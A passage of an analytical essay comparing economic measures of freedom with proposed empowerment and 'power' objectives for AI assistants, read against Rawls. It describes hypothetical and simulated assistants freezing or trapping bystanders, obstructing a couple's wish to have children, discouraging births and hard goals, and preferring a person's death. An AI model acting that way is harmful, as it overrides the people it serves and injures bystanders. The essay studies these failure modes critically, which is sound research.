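Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. If the set already contains a carpenter in brown, a carpenter in green adds only the weight of green, while a nurse in white adds the weights of both nursing and white. Pattanaik and Xu's count is the special case in which every option has one attribute that no other option shares, and all the weights are equal.

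Let each career have a weight of 1 and each colour a weight of *w*. Town A has three careers and three colours, so its diversity is 3 + 3*w*. Town B has one career and eight colours, so its diversity is 1 + 8*w*. Town A is more diverse if *w* is below 0.4, and town B is more diverse if *w* is above 0.4. The theory therefore replaces a vague sense that the colours are "nearly the same" with a precise question, whether a colour matters more than two fifths as much as a career, but it does not determine *w*.

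### Tastes a person may come to have

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a mathematical form to a reason for keeping options open that also lies behind Rawls's rule of postponement: people may not yet know what they will want. Kreps considered a person who ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later, and who meets two conditions. She never ranks a menu below a smaller menu that it contains. And if adding some options to a menu would not improve it, adding them would still not improve it after the menu had grown in other ways. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and used this formula:

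value of a menu = Σ (value of the best option on the menu, according to each possible taste)

Suppose the school-leaver will turn out to care either about her career or about her colour. She is equally likely to want each of the three careers in the first case and each of the eight colours in the second, and getting what she wants is worth 1 in either case. Town A then has the higher value if the chance that she will care about her career is above about 48 percent. If getting the right career is worth ten times as much as getting the right colour, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. The weight of each possible taste is therefore its probability multiplied by its strength. Only this product affects her ranking of menus, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a taste is likely but weak or unlikely but strong.

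Kreps's approach has the advantage of taking the weights from the person herself rather than from an economist. But his theorem starts from her ranking of menus. We can use it to infer her possible tastes from that ranking, but it gives us no way to rank menus for someone whose tastes we know nothing about.

An observer who knows nothing about a person's tastes could treat all tastes as equally likely, but this gives equal weight to each item on the list of options, and the list may already distinguish eight colours of uniform. Kenneth Arrow proposed a formula in 1995 that averages over possible tastes according to their probabilities. Foster notes that if every possible order of preference is equally likely, this formula can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count. For example, suppose a person will value three options at 0, 1 and 2, in an order we cannot predict. A menu with one option is worth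 1 on average, a menu with two is worth about 1.67, and the full menu is worth 2. These averages depend only on how many options are on the menu.

### What the world model records

The AI measures have the same problem. Empowerment depends on what the world model includes in a state. If a state records careers but not colours, the school-leaver has 1.58 bits of empowerment in town A and none in town B. If it records both, she has 1.58 bits in A and 3 in B. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would send her to a different town in each case, although neither she nor the towns had changed.

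Recording some details does not affect the comparison. If both towns let every worker choose among the eight colours, recording the colours would add 3 bits to each town. Town A would have log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits and town B would have 3, so A would keep its lead of 1.58 bits. Details that the person cannot influence add nothing to empowerment. Recording a detail can distort the comparison when people control it in one situation but not in another.

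Under the original definition of empowerment, the agent's own senses determine which options count as different. A colour-blind carpenter might have very little empowerment in town B, while one with good eyesight would have 3 bits. For an AI assistant, the designers or the training process determine which differences count. A model trained to predict camera images might represent uniforms in detail, because they are easy to see, and careers poorly, because a teacher and a nurse on a bus can look much alike. The assistant would then act as if colours mattered more than careers, even though nobody had decided that they do.

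Economists who use information theory to measure freedom acknowledge that this is a choice about values. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) asks how a policy maker should compare institutions without knowing what the people in them want. He measures freedom as the mutual information between what people do and what happens to them. This equals Suppes's entropy if people control their outcomes perfectly. For a single choice, effective empowerment uses the same quantity.

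Rommeswinkel has the policy maker decide which differences between outcomes count, and calls these distinctions normative. In one of his examples, a traveller can walk to work or wait for a bus. If she waits and the driver doesn't stop, she has to walk and arrives late. Suppose she waits half the time and the driver never stops. She has 1 bit of freedom if arriving late counts as a different outcome from arriving on time, and none if the policy maker considers the delay negligible. Rommeswinkel cites the economist Robert Sugden for the point that every measure of freedom of choice depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

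### What people already do

Effective empowerment adds another set of weights because it depends on how people now behave. Myers and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage. If nobody in town B cares about colours and everyone wears brown, the colours add nothing to the score, which is what we want.

Rommeswinkel gives a better argument for using behaviour. In Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, bus drivers often made black passengers give up their seats to white passengers. By his account, the law did not require passengers to yield, but the police arrested those who refused, and they could lose their jobs. Counting the options gives 1 bit, because a passenger could either yield or refuse. But only a handful of women dared to refuse. If 99 passengers in 100 yielded, their choice would carry only about 0.08 bits, which better reflects how little freedom they had.

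The low figure is right here because the threat explains the behaviour. If 99 passengers in 100 had given up their seats out of kindness, with no threat, the figure would have been the same. Rommeswinkel's policy maker can tell the two situations apart because the full criterion adds a separate term, containing the policy maker's own values, for how good or bad each outcome is. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment has no such term.

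Behaviour can also reflect prospects that were poor in the past. Sen has long argued that people who live with deprivation often learn to hope for less. Suppose that in one district of town A, employers have always refused to hire local people as teachers or nurses. Out of every hundred school-leavers there, 98 apply to be carpenters, one tries teaching and one tries nursing, and all of them end up as carpenters. Their choice of career carries 0 bits. If an assistant persuaded the employers to stop discriminating, but people went on applying as before, the choice would carry about 0.16 bits. If carpenters in town B wear all eight uniform colours equally often, a ninth colour would add log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits, so the assistant would score slightly higher by adding the colour than by ending the discrimination.

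More people in the district might apply for teaching and nursing once they saw others succeed, and the score would then rise. Myers and colleagues say their experiments include people who change their behaviour while the assistant is learning. But an assistant that looks about ten steps ahead would miss a change that takes ten years. It would also receive little credit for telling people that the jobs were now open to them, unless they acted quickly.

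Myers and colleagues' theorem linking effective empowerment to reward uses yet another set of weights. Its skill coverage assumption gives each state the same share of the reward on average. If the world model represents eleven outcomes as separate states, three in town A and eight in town B, town B's outcomes receive on average 8/11 of the reward, or about 73 percent. If the model represents town B's eight colours as one state, town B's share falls to 25 percent.

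We can also calculate the average share of the total reward a person would get by always picking the best outcome available in each town. With eleven outcomes, the share is about 0.17 in town A and 0.25 in town B. With four outcomes, it is about 0.46 in A and 0.25 in B. An assumption that sounds neutral therefore favours whichever town is modelled in more detail.

### Goals in place of options

Heitzig and Potham avoid some of this by counting goals instead of states. A goal can cover many states, so "become a carpenter" can be a single goal that a person attains in any colour. But their axiom I1 makes all goals count equally, as anonymity does for options. If a person can attain each goal either with certainty or not at all, individual power ranks her situations by the number of goals she can attain, just as Pattanaik and Xu rank them by the number of options.

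In this simple case, Heitzig and Potham's formula has the same form as Nehring and Puppe's, which they do not cite. An attribute picks out a set of options, a goal picks out a set of states, and each counts once if the person can reach any member of its set. Heitzig and Potham's list of goals therefore works like a list of attributes, and I1 gives each attribute a weight of 1.

Suppose a designer lists three careers and eight colours as possible goals. A person can attain all three careers and three of the colours in town A, and one career and all eight colours in town B. The robot prefers town B because it offers nine goals and town A offers six. Now suppose the designer splits each career into full-time, part-time and self-employed work, and both towns allow all three. Town A then offers twelve goals and town B eleven, so the robot prefers town A. Listing a career three times has the same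 effect as giving it three times the weight of a colour. I1 therefore does not rule out unequal weights, because a designer can create them by dividing some goals more finely than others.

Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem in an appendix, where they say that a separate list of goals can cause distortions, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variations than others and some may be much broader. Their rule that every state must meet at least one goal cannot prevent this, since a list of careers satisfies it as easily as a list of careers and colours.

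They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without collecting data about particular people. That might prevent a developer from choosing the list to suit itself. But if the number of variations rose with the number of distinctions people make in writing, the robot would give more weight to goals that people write about in detail, such as choosing a restaurant, than to goals they write much less about, such as being able to get out of bed without help.

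Another way to avoid choosing goals is to count every possible set of outcomes as a goal. Eleven outcomes form 2,047 non-empty sets. A person in town A can attain 1,792 of them, all except those made up entirely of town B's outcomes. A person in town B can attain 2,040. Town B again scores higher, though by only 0.19 bits. It has to, because a list of goals that treats all outcomes alike can distinguish two sets of options with certain outcomes only by their size.

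### Making every state a goal

The appendix proposes a different remedy. Instead of writing a separate list, the designer makes each state in the world model a goal. In the simplest case, where no two courses of events lead to the same state, individual power then follows from this equation:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′ | s)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′ | s) is the probability that the person reaches s′ if she tries. The 1 at the start counts the present state, which she has already reached. This formula is quicker to compute because the robot no longer has to go through the goals one by one. Developers also no longer have a separate list to adjust.

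In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had considered and rejected a similar idea, with single states as goals. They thought such goals were too specific for complex situations and expected the resulting set to behave badly when somebody refined the world model. The two towns illustrate the second problem. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, if the world model leaves out the colours, the equation gives town A 1 + 3 = 4, or 2 bits, and town B 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. If the model includes the colours, town B gets 1 + 8 = 9, or about 3.17 bits, and overtakes town A.

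Details that nobody controls now make a difference too. Suppose employers in town A assign each new worker at random to one of four buildings, and the world model records which one. There are twelve states to aim for, and a person has a 1/4 chance of reaching whichever one they choose. Each state adds 1/16, so the total is 1 + 12/16 = 1.75, or about 0.81 bits. Town B, with no colours recorded and only one building, still has 1 bit. Recording the building has put the town with one career ahead of the town with three, although nobody cares which building they work in.

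The total also depends on the order in which the model records events. If workers learn their career first and their building one step later, each career state counts as a separate goal, and Town A's total becomes 1 + 3 × (1 + 4/16) = 4.75, or about 2.25 bits.

Dividing a life into more stages can give a person power even when she has no choice. Suppose town B's carpenters pass automatically through ten grades, and the world model records each grade as a separate state. A new arrival will attain all ten whatever she does, so the total is 1 + 10 = 11, or about 3.46 bits, more than she gets from a free choice among three careers in the first calculation.

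The remedy therefore moves the choice of goals into the design of the world model. This may still be an improvement, because a world model has to make accurate predictions, and outsiders can test them. But we can't decide how much detail to include from accuracy alone, because a model that predicts careers correctly is accurate whether or not it also predicts buildings. Heitzig and Potham themselves name the level of detail as a possible source of faults.

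Goals that cover many states avoid the problem with the buildings. A person who wants to be a nurse succeeds in any of the four buildings, so her chance of success stays at 1 however closely the model describes them. But somebody must decide which states belong together. These examples suggest that it is hard for a designer to have goals that both follow automatically from the world model and stay the same when the model becomes more detailed.

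### Learning the weights

Heitzig and Potham's other suggestion is the middle ground in which the robot learns which goals are likelier. A weighted average over goals then replaces the plain sum:

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

Here p(g) is the robot's current probability that the person has goal g, and C(s, g) is the chance of reaching it, as before. If the robot learned that hardly anybody cares about the colour of a uniform, the colours would stop mattering, however many the world model recorded. Weighting goals by probability is the most promising way to correct a bad list. But it requires the robot to infer goals again, and different goals can still produce the same behaviour.

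A robot that learned p(g) from how often people pursue each goal would also miss how much each goal matters to them. A carpenter who picks a colour every working day, 250 days a year, makes that choice 2,500 times in ten years but may choose a career only once. The robot would give the colours together 2,500 times the weight of the careers. In Kreps's formula, the strength of a taste can make up for its rarity, but p(g) is only a probability. To correct the weights, the robot would need to know how much each goal is worth to the person, which is effectively a utility function.

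Learned weights can also reflect people's adaptation to the options they expect to have. A robot that watched the district where almost everybody applies for carpentry would conclude that few people there want to teach, and would put little effort into opening the schools to them. Heitzig and Potham's original formula uses equal weights, which are crude but don't depend on those expectations, so it gives teaching the same weight there as anywhere else.

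The average can also give the robot a reason to discourage people from pursuing difficult goals. Suppose a man has a 10 percent chance of becoming a nurse and can certainly have the colour he likes. If the robot considers it 90 percent likely that he wants to be a nurse and 10 percent likely that he only wants the colour, the sum is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, or about −3.2 bits. If he gives up on nursing and these probabilities are reversed, the sum is 0.901, or about −0.15 bits. His score rises by about 3 bits although his prospects are no better, so a robot that could predict this change would have a reason to discourage him from nursing. The version with equal weights does not create this incentive.

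The original list still matters even if the robot can learn. If a robot that starts out ignorant divides its initial probabilities equally among eight colours and three careers, it starts with a probability of 8/11 that a person's goal is a colour. Evidence can correct this for people it has observed for a long time, but not for a stranger. If the robot also unlearns, so that people remain free to change their minds, its probabilities will drift back towards the starting point.

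Kreps's theorem suggests another source of weights. An assistant could ask the school-leaver which town's opportunities she would rather have, which she may be able to answer years before she knows which job she wants. Her answer would show that she gives more weight to careers than to colours, and it would take account of how strongly she might want an option as well as how likely she is to want it. But it would also reflect her present expectations, including any she has lowered, and she could answer only a few such questions about the countless details in a world model.

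### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons do not need weights. Foster defines one set of options as giving at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's for every taste the person might turn out to have. He develops the same approach in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010). The approach requires a list of possible tastes, but not their probabilities or strengths.

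If the school-leaver might want to be a nurse and might also want to be a carpenter in green, neither town gives her more effective freedom than the other, since each would disappoint her in one of these cases. If we are sure that she will never care about colour, town A gives her more, because it suits her at least as well as town B if she wants to be a carpenter and better if she wants to teach or nurse. We still have to decide which tastes are possible, but only by answering yes or no for each one. If we allow every possible taste, Foster shows that the approach can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other.

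An assistant could follow this rule by acting only when it adds options and removes none. It could tell people about a job they had not heard of, or unlock a door that nobody needs to keep shut. It could not choose between the two towns for the school-leaver. It could repair a lift only if the repair were free. If the owner has to pay with money set aside for the roof, the assistant again needs weights to compare being able to go upstairs with staying dry.

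## Whose abilities count, and how are they combined?

An owner who pays for a lift with the roof money gives up one of her own options to get another. When an assistant serves one person among many, somebody else may lose options instead. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, which lets her arrange her week more freely but makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange theirs. The colleagues are bystanders, people affected by an assistant that serves somebody else. The assistant's objective leaves them out, though nobody designed it to harm them.

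### What bystanders lose

Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss by comparing two assistants:

bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(actual assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over a whole run, with later steps counting slightly less. The assistant has disempowered the bystander if it leaves him with less influence over where he ends up than a reference assistant that acts at random would.

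The researchers generated 400 small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal, and each got a new goal on reaching it. In every gridworld, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. They call the second approach goal inference, but according to an appendix, this assistant could observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses are unlikely to explain its results. The table gives the share of gridworlds in which the bystander lost empowerment.

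| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but almost certainly are not in the last two.

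The assistant that helped with the user's goal froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's future options on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them. If this explanation is right, the empowerment assistant froze him less often because its model of him was crude, not because its objective gave him any weight, and a better model might make it freeze him more often.

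The rates are shares of gridworlds, so they don't show how much each bystander lost. They also depend on which assistant is used for comparison. In one gridworld the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave him there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed him by accident. It would not count if the comparison were an assistant that never touched a box. Choosing the comparison requires deciding what the bystander could reasonably expect, as with the vase on the conveyor belt.

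### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which used joint empowerment to train teams of machines. It combined empowerment with an ordinary task reward, because empowerment alone encourages machines to react to each other whether or not the reactions are useful. Yang and colleagues' assistant had no task reward to correct for this.

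They tested it in 110 further layouts, in which a person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander earned more reward under the joint objective and the user earned less.

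The user's loss under the joint version could drive customers to a company that doesn't sell it, because people who buy an assistant will usually prefer one that puts them first. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but say the problem gives no basis for choosing the right weights. They also note that the assistant would need to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

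Another weakness of a sum is that it is 4 bits whether two people have 2 bits each or one has 4 bits and the other has none.

### A total that gives most weight to the weakest

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, the measure based on how many goals each person can attain, in a way that does depend on its distribution:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

I is one person's individual power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. We can think of 2^(−ξ × I) as that person's shortfall. With ξ = 1, the shortfall is 1 for a person with 0 bits of power, 1/2 for 1 bit and 1/4 for 2 bits. The formula adds up everyone's shortfalls, and the minus sign makes P higher when the total is lower.

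If one person has 1 bit and another has 3, their shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.125, which add up to 0.625, so P = −log₂ 0.625, or about 0.68. If both have 2 bits, their shortfalls add up to 0.5 and P is 1. The robot therefore prefers the equal arrangement, although both arrangements total 4 bits.

Most of the formula follows from axioms, as individual power does. One of them, P5, requires that the ranking of two situations stay the same if everybody's capabilities shrink by the same factor, which takes the same number of bits from each person. Together with some standard conditions, this leaves three possibilities. The measure can add up the bits themselves, add up a quantity that grows ever faster with each bit, or add up shortfalls. Three further axioms favour shortfalls:

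- P4, disempowerment focus: adding an all-powerful person to the population does not change P.
- P6, inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as their order does not reverse.
- P7, limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

With the other axioms in place, either P6 or P7 is enough to rule out the first two possibilities.

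P6 is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Heitzig and Potham reverse when they combine one person's goals. It is more demanding than it looks because its unit is the bit. A person with 3 bits can attain eight goals for certain, and a person with 1 bit can attain two. Moving one bit from the first to the second leaves each with four goals. Under P6, this is an improvement, even though the first person loses four goals and the second gains two.

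The formula does not always favour equal shares of resources. If two patients together can afford only one operation, splitting the money equally leaves both untreated. Heitzig and Potham note that their robot would concentrate resources on one person when a person's power rises steeply enough with the resources they receive.

### How many people can outweigh one?

Corollary 4.1 limits when gains to others can outweigh one person's loss under the formula. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to *k* people who each started with 1 bit can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0.

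With ξ = 1, this prevents one other person's gains from outweighing a person's loss of her only bit, but two other people's gains can still outweigh it. Two people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1. If the first loses her bit, her shortfall alone is 1, and the second person's shortfall still adds something to the total, however powerful he becomes. Three people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1.5. If one drops to 0 and the others rise to 3 bits, the total falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so P goes up. Protecting a person against the gains of a million others takes a ξ of about 20, and against those of everybody alive, about 33.

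In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that the robot would have no incentive to take away a person's last choice between two things. They tested this setting in a small simulation, where the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way in all five training runs. The simulation included only one person, so it did not test how ξ affects conflicts between people.

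Heitzig and Potham connect this protection with the idea of minimal individual rights, which they cite in defence of such strong inequality aversion. The formula does not quite guarantee such rights, because a minimal right would protect a fixed floor, whereas this protection depends on how much other people have. Because of P5, the corollary holds at every level of power, not only for the last bit, so someone who drops from 1,024 goals to 512 has just as much protection against others with 1,024 goals as someone who loses her last choice has against others with two. The robot can take even a person's last bit to help someone who is worse off. With ξ = 1, it would do so to raise the other person from 0 bits to 2.

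### How close does this come to the difference principle?

The three economic systems from the earlier example show the effect of ξ. Here each group counts as one person, and its power in bits is a tenth of its earlier share.

| System | Power of the two groups (bits) | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1.2 and 3.0 | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| Third | 1.1 and 6.0 | 1.05 | 2.20 |

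The robot chooses the third system when ξ = 1, as a planner who maximises the total would, and the second when ξ = 2, in line with the difference principle.

Heitzig and Potham do not compare their formula with the difference principle, but we can derive the connection. Let *m* be the power of the least powerful person and *n* the number of people. That person's shortfall is 2^(−ξm), and nobody else's is larger, so the total lies between 2^(−ξm) and *n* × 2^(−ξm). Taking logarithms and dividing by ξ, which does not affect the ranking, gives:

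m − (log₂ n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m

As ξ grows, the left side approaches *m*, so in the limit the ranking depends only on the least powerful person. If two arrangements leave that person equally powerful, the ranking depends on the next least powerful person. For very large ξ, the formula is therefore the difference principle with individual power in place of an index of primary goods. The convergence is slow in large populations. With eight billion people and ξ = 33, P/ξ can still be about one bit below *m*.

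A large ξ also has a drawback. Suppose a patient with severe dementia has 0.1 bits of power, and the robot could raise this to 0.11 by taking 1 bit from each of a thousand people who have 5 bits each. With ξ = 1, the robot would not make this trade. With ξ = 20, the value that protects one person against a million, it would make the trade even if a million people each had to lose a bit.

Rawls avoids this choice because the priority of liberty already protects each person's basic freedoms from the majority, so the difference principle does not have to. He also sets aside extreme cases like the patient's. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, ξ has to be high to protect individuals from the majority, but low to limit what the majority owes to people who are very hard to help.

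### Adding up over time and chance

P describes a single moment. Heitzig and Potham combine the moments of one possible future into a score T, then combine the possible futures into a score L:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × P)

L = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−ρ × T)

In the first formula, P is the aggregate at step *t*, γ is the robot's discount factor, and η (eta) sets how strongly the robot prefers steady power to fluctuating power. In the second, ρ (rho) sets how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty. With ρ = 1, a future that will certainly have a T of 2 gets an L of 2, while equal chances of 1 and 3 get about 1.68. The robot can calculate L one step at a time only if ρ = 1, which is a practical reason to choose that value, in addition to the moral one.

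Combining people first and moments second gives taking turns the same score as a permanent hierarchy. Suppose Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1 on the first day, and they swap on the second. P is the same on both days, and it would also be the same if Ann kept her 3 bits and Ben stayed at 1. Rawls would distinguish the two cases because he compares what people can expect over a whole life. An appendix to Heitzig and Potham's paper describes the opposite order, in which the robot scores each person's whole future first. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, this order ranks taking turns higher. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first mainly for pragmatic reasons, one of which is that it gives the robot a single figure for how much power people have now.

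A strong preference for steadiness can also discourage saving. If people are gaining power over time, they have the least now, so a robot with a large η has a reason to use up now what it could have left for later. Rawls saw a similar difficulty and did not apply the difference principle between generations. He proposed a separate principle of just savings and denied that a person's position in time matters in itself. Heitzig and Potham's axioms, by contrast, require the robot to prefer power sooner. If γ is 0.99 per year, a loss a century from now counts for about 37 percent of the same loss today.

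Because every moment adds a shortfall, a longer future can score lower than a shorter one. If a single person would have 2 bits for a very long time, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, each moment adds 0.25 and the discounted total shortfall is about 25. If the person died at once and the world model recorded the death as a single final state with 0 bits, the total would be only 1, so the robot would prefer the death. Modelling death as a state that repeats for ever avoids this, because the total for death is then about 100. Heitzig and Potham use such a repeating state in an example about a robot that its user can destroy, but their general definition allows futures that end.

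Somebody has to choose a value for each of these parameters:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| People's discount factor | Goals that take a long time to reach count for more |
| ζ | Reliable goals count for more |
| ξ | People with little power count for more |
| η | The robot keeps power steadier over time |
| The robot's discount factor | The distant future counts for more |
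| ρ | The robot avoids uncertainty more |
| β | The robot picks the highest-scoring action more consistently |

The last parameter guards against mistakes in the rest. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they don't want the robot to pursue the highest score regardless of the consequences.

### Who is on the list?

A robot needs a list of people before it can combine their abilities. Heitzig and Potham say that deciding who counts as human, and how to treat populations of different sizes, are likely to cause problems in very large applications, as they do in welfare theory. In their formula, population size matters even in a very small group. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If a third person is born who will also have 2 bits, the total shortfall rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and P falls to about 0.42. Even a newcomer with 10 bits lowers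 P slightly. A robot that added people to its list at birth would therefore have a reason to discourage births.

The designer could instead list everybody who might ever be born and give them 0 bits until they exist. Each would then have a shortfall of 1, which birth would reduce, so the robot would have a reason to cause as many births as possible. Dividing the total by the number of people would avoid both results but violate P4, because adding an all-powerful person would then raise P. It would also let the robot improve its score by removing people with below-average power from the list.

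The AI measure has to score every possible population, because a robot that influences housing, medicine or wages may also influence how many people are born. Rawls does not face this problem in the same form. His parties represent people who will exist, and they ask what institutions each generation owes the next without knowing which generation they belong to.

Leaving people off the list matters even when the population is fixed. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, the assistant could see the bystander, but its objective did not include the bystander. A company could produce the same result with Heitzig and Potham's formula by listing only its customers. The formula would then be fair among the customers, but any losses to their neighbours would not affect P.

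### Power over other people

Some abilities involve controlling what other people do. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a post on LessWrong, lists "people enforcing their wills upon others" as a form of disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they have not investigated people's influence over each other's power and leave it to future research.

Their formula resists some kinds of domination. If Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1, and she gains control of his only choice, she has 4 bits and he has none. With ξ = 1, the total shortfall rises from 0.625 to about 1.06. But the formula responds to Ben's loss, not to the gap between them. If Ann's power rose from 5 bits to 20 while his rose from 2 to 2.1, P would go up. Under P4, even an all-powerful neighbour would make no difference as long as the world model predicted that he would leave everyone else alone, although they would then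 have their options only because he chose not to interfere.

Such gaps matter most to Rawls in politics. He requires the political liberties, but not the other basic liberties, to have "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar talents and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their income or class. He treats the political liberties differently because citizens compete to influence the same decisions. A rich person's donations can therefore make a poor person's vote less useful, whereas a rich person's larger library does not make a poor person's freedom to read less useful. Rawls therefore supports measures such as public funding of elections and limits on private contributions.

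A measure of individual power hardly reflects political equality. In a close election with a million voters, a woman has about a 50 percent chance of seeing her preferred candidate win, whether or not she can vote. Losing the vote would lower that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which the robot could offset by slightly improving her chance of getting a restaurant table. Her vote matters to Rawls mainly because it gives her the same standing as other citizens, which a probability of success does not measure.

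Leaving control over other people out of the list of goals would go too far, because parents need to keep small children off the road and judges need to decide cases. Rawls counts the powers of offices among the primary goods, but he attaches them to positions that are open to all and limited by law. To copy this, the robot would need to know whether a person holds authority under fair rules, which it cannot work out from how many goals the person can attain.

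### Who may choose the numbers?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The scheduling assistant may be directly aligned with the manager and still fail her colleagues. Economists call such effects externalities because they fall on people other than the person who causes them. Since the operator often gains from them, Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment will generally need outside intervention through social norms, laws, markets or technical design.

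They discuss several formulas for weighing people's interests, including a "Rawlsian" one that maximises the utility of the worst-off person. (Rawls compares primary goods, not utility.) They warn that imposing a bad formula does harm even if the intentions are good. Someone who runs an AI system for society's benefit "would become a dictator" if he misjudged society's preferences or they later changed. They see this as a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct him. This warning applies directly to a developer who picks ξ for millions of households.

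Korinek and Balwit point out, citing Arrow's theorem, that democratic votes will not always produce a consistent answer. They propose that AI systems should at least follow the rankings on which nearly everybody agrees, and describe rights as a common way of recording such agreement. Under this proposal, people who disagree about ξ can still rule out the first of the three economic systems, because both groups have more power in the second and third, which makes those two better for every value of ξ. They cannot choose between the second and third without narrowing the range of ξ.

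Not every assistant needs to settle this question. Rawls holds that once institutions are just, people may pursue their own aims within the rules. Similarly, a personal assistant could put its user first within limits that also protect bystanders. In their appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an assistant that serves its current user but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This is less demanding than the joint objective, because the assistant does not have to give a stranger's convenience the same weight as its user's. However, aggregate power can stay level while one bystander loses power and others gain it, so how well the limit protects individuals depends on ξ.

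A legislature could set ξ, much as Rawls leaves the details of his index to legislation. But under Corollary 4.1, ξ determines how many people it takes to outweigh one, so a majority that expects to stay a majority has an interest in a low value. For the same reason, Rawls would not leave the basic liberties to an ordinary vote. His original position suits the problem better, since people who did not know whether they would be the user, the bystander or the patient with dementia could not choose ξ to favor themselves. They would still have to weigh protecting minorities against limiting what others lose to help people who can gain very little, and they could not secure both with only one parameter.

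## Can an AI give people more options and leave them worse off?

The formulas for combining people's power assume that each person is better off when their own measured power increases. This assumption can fail even when an assistant serves only one person and affects no one else.

### Choices that close other choices

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues write that pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others, which is perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children.

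An example using individual power shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose a couple, whom we count as one person, can attain any of 16 goals, one of which is to have a child, so they have 4 bits of power. If they have the child, they can attain 8 goals, including that one, which gives them 3 bits. If the assistant prevents them from ever having one, for instance by discarding every letter from the fertility clinic, they keep the other 15 goals, or about 3.9 bits. With ξ = η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per year, obstruction gets the higher long-term score whenever the couple's chance of having a child in a given year is above about 1 in 1,400. This calculation leaves out the child, whose arrival would lower the population's score further. The assistant therefore has little incentive to interfere with couples who don't want children, and the incentive grows with a couple's chance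 of having one.

A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem for an irreversible choice like becoming a parent. It worked for Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper, which stopped blocking the dead end with the apple once it looked further ahead, but the leader in that test could walk out of the dead end again. For parenthood, raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 1 in 14,000, because the assistant counts many more years of lost options. The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward doesn't help either, since it assumes that every state stays reachable.

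A model of the couple's actual goals does better. Suppose the assistant considers it 90 percent likely that they want a child and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among the other goals. The weighted sum is then 1 before they decide, about 0.95 after the birth and 0.1 if the assistant obstructs them. Measured in bits, they lose 0.08 from the birth and 3.3 from the obstruction. This solves the problem for couples whose wishes the assistant knows, but it brings back the need to infer goals.

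An assistant has some reason to be cautious about people's commitments. The psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported in 2013 that people typically underestimate how much they will change, so they probably make some commitments too early. That could justify asking a question before someone gets a large tattoo. It is a poor reason to encourage a couple to delay having children, because waiting helps only if it teaches people something, and the couple may learn little about being parents by waiting. Some abilities, such as playing the cello well, also take thousands of hours of practice, so people can gain them only by giving up other things they could have done.

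### Too many options

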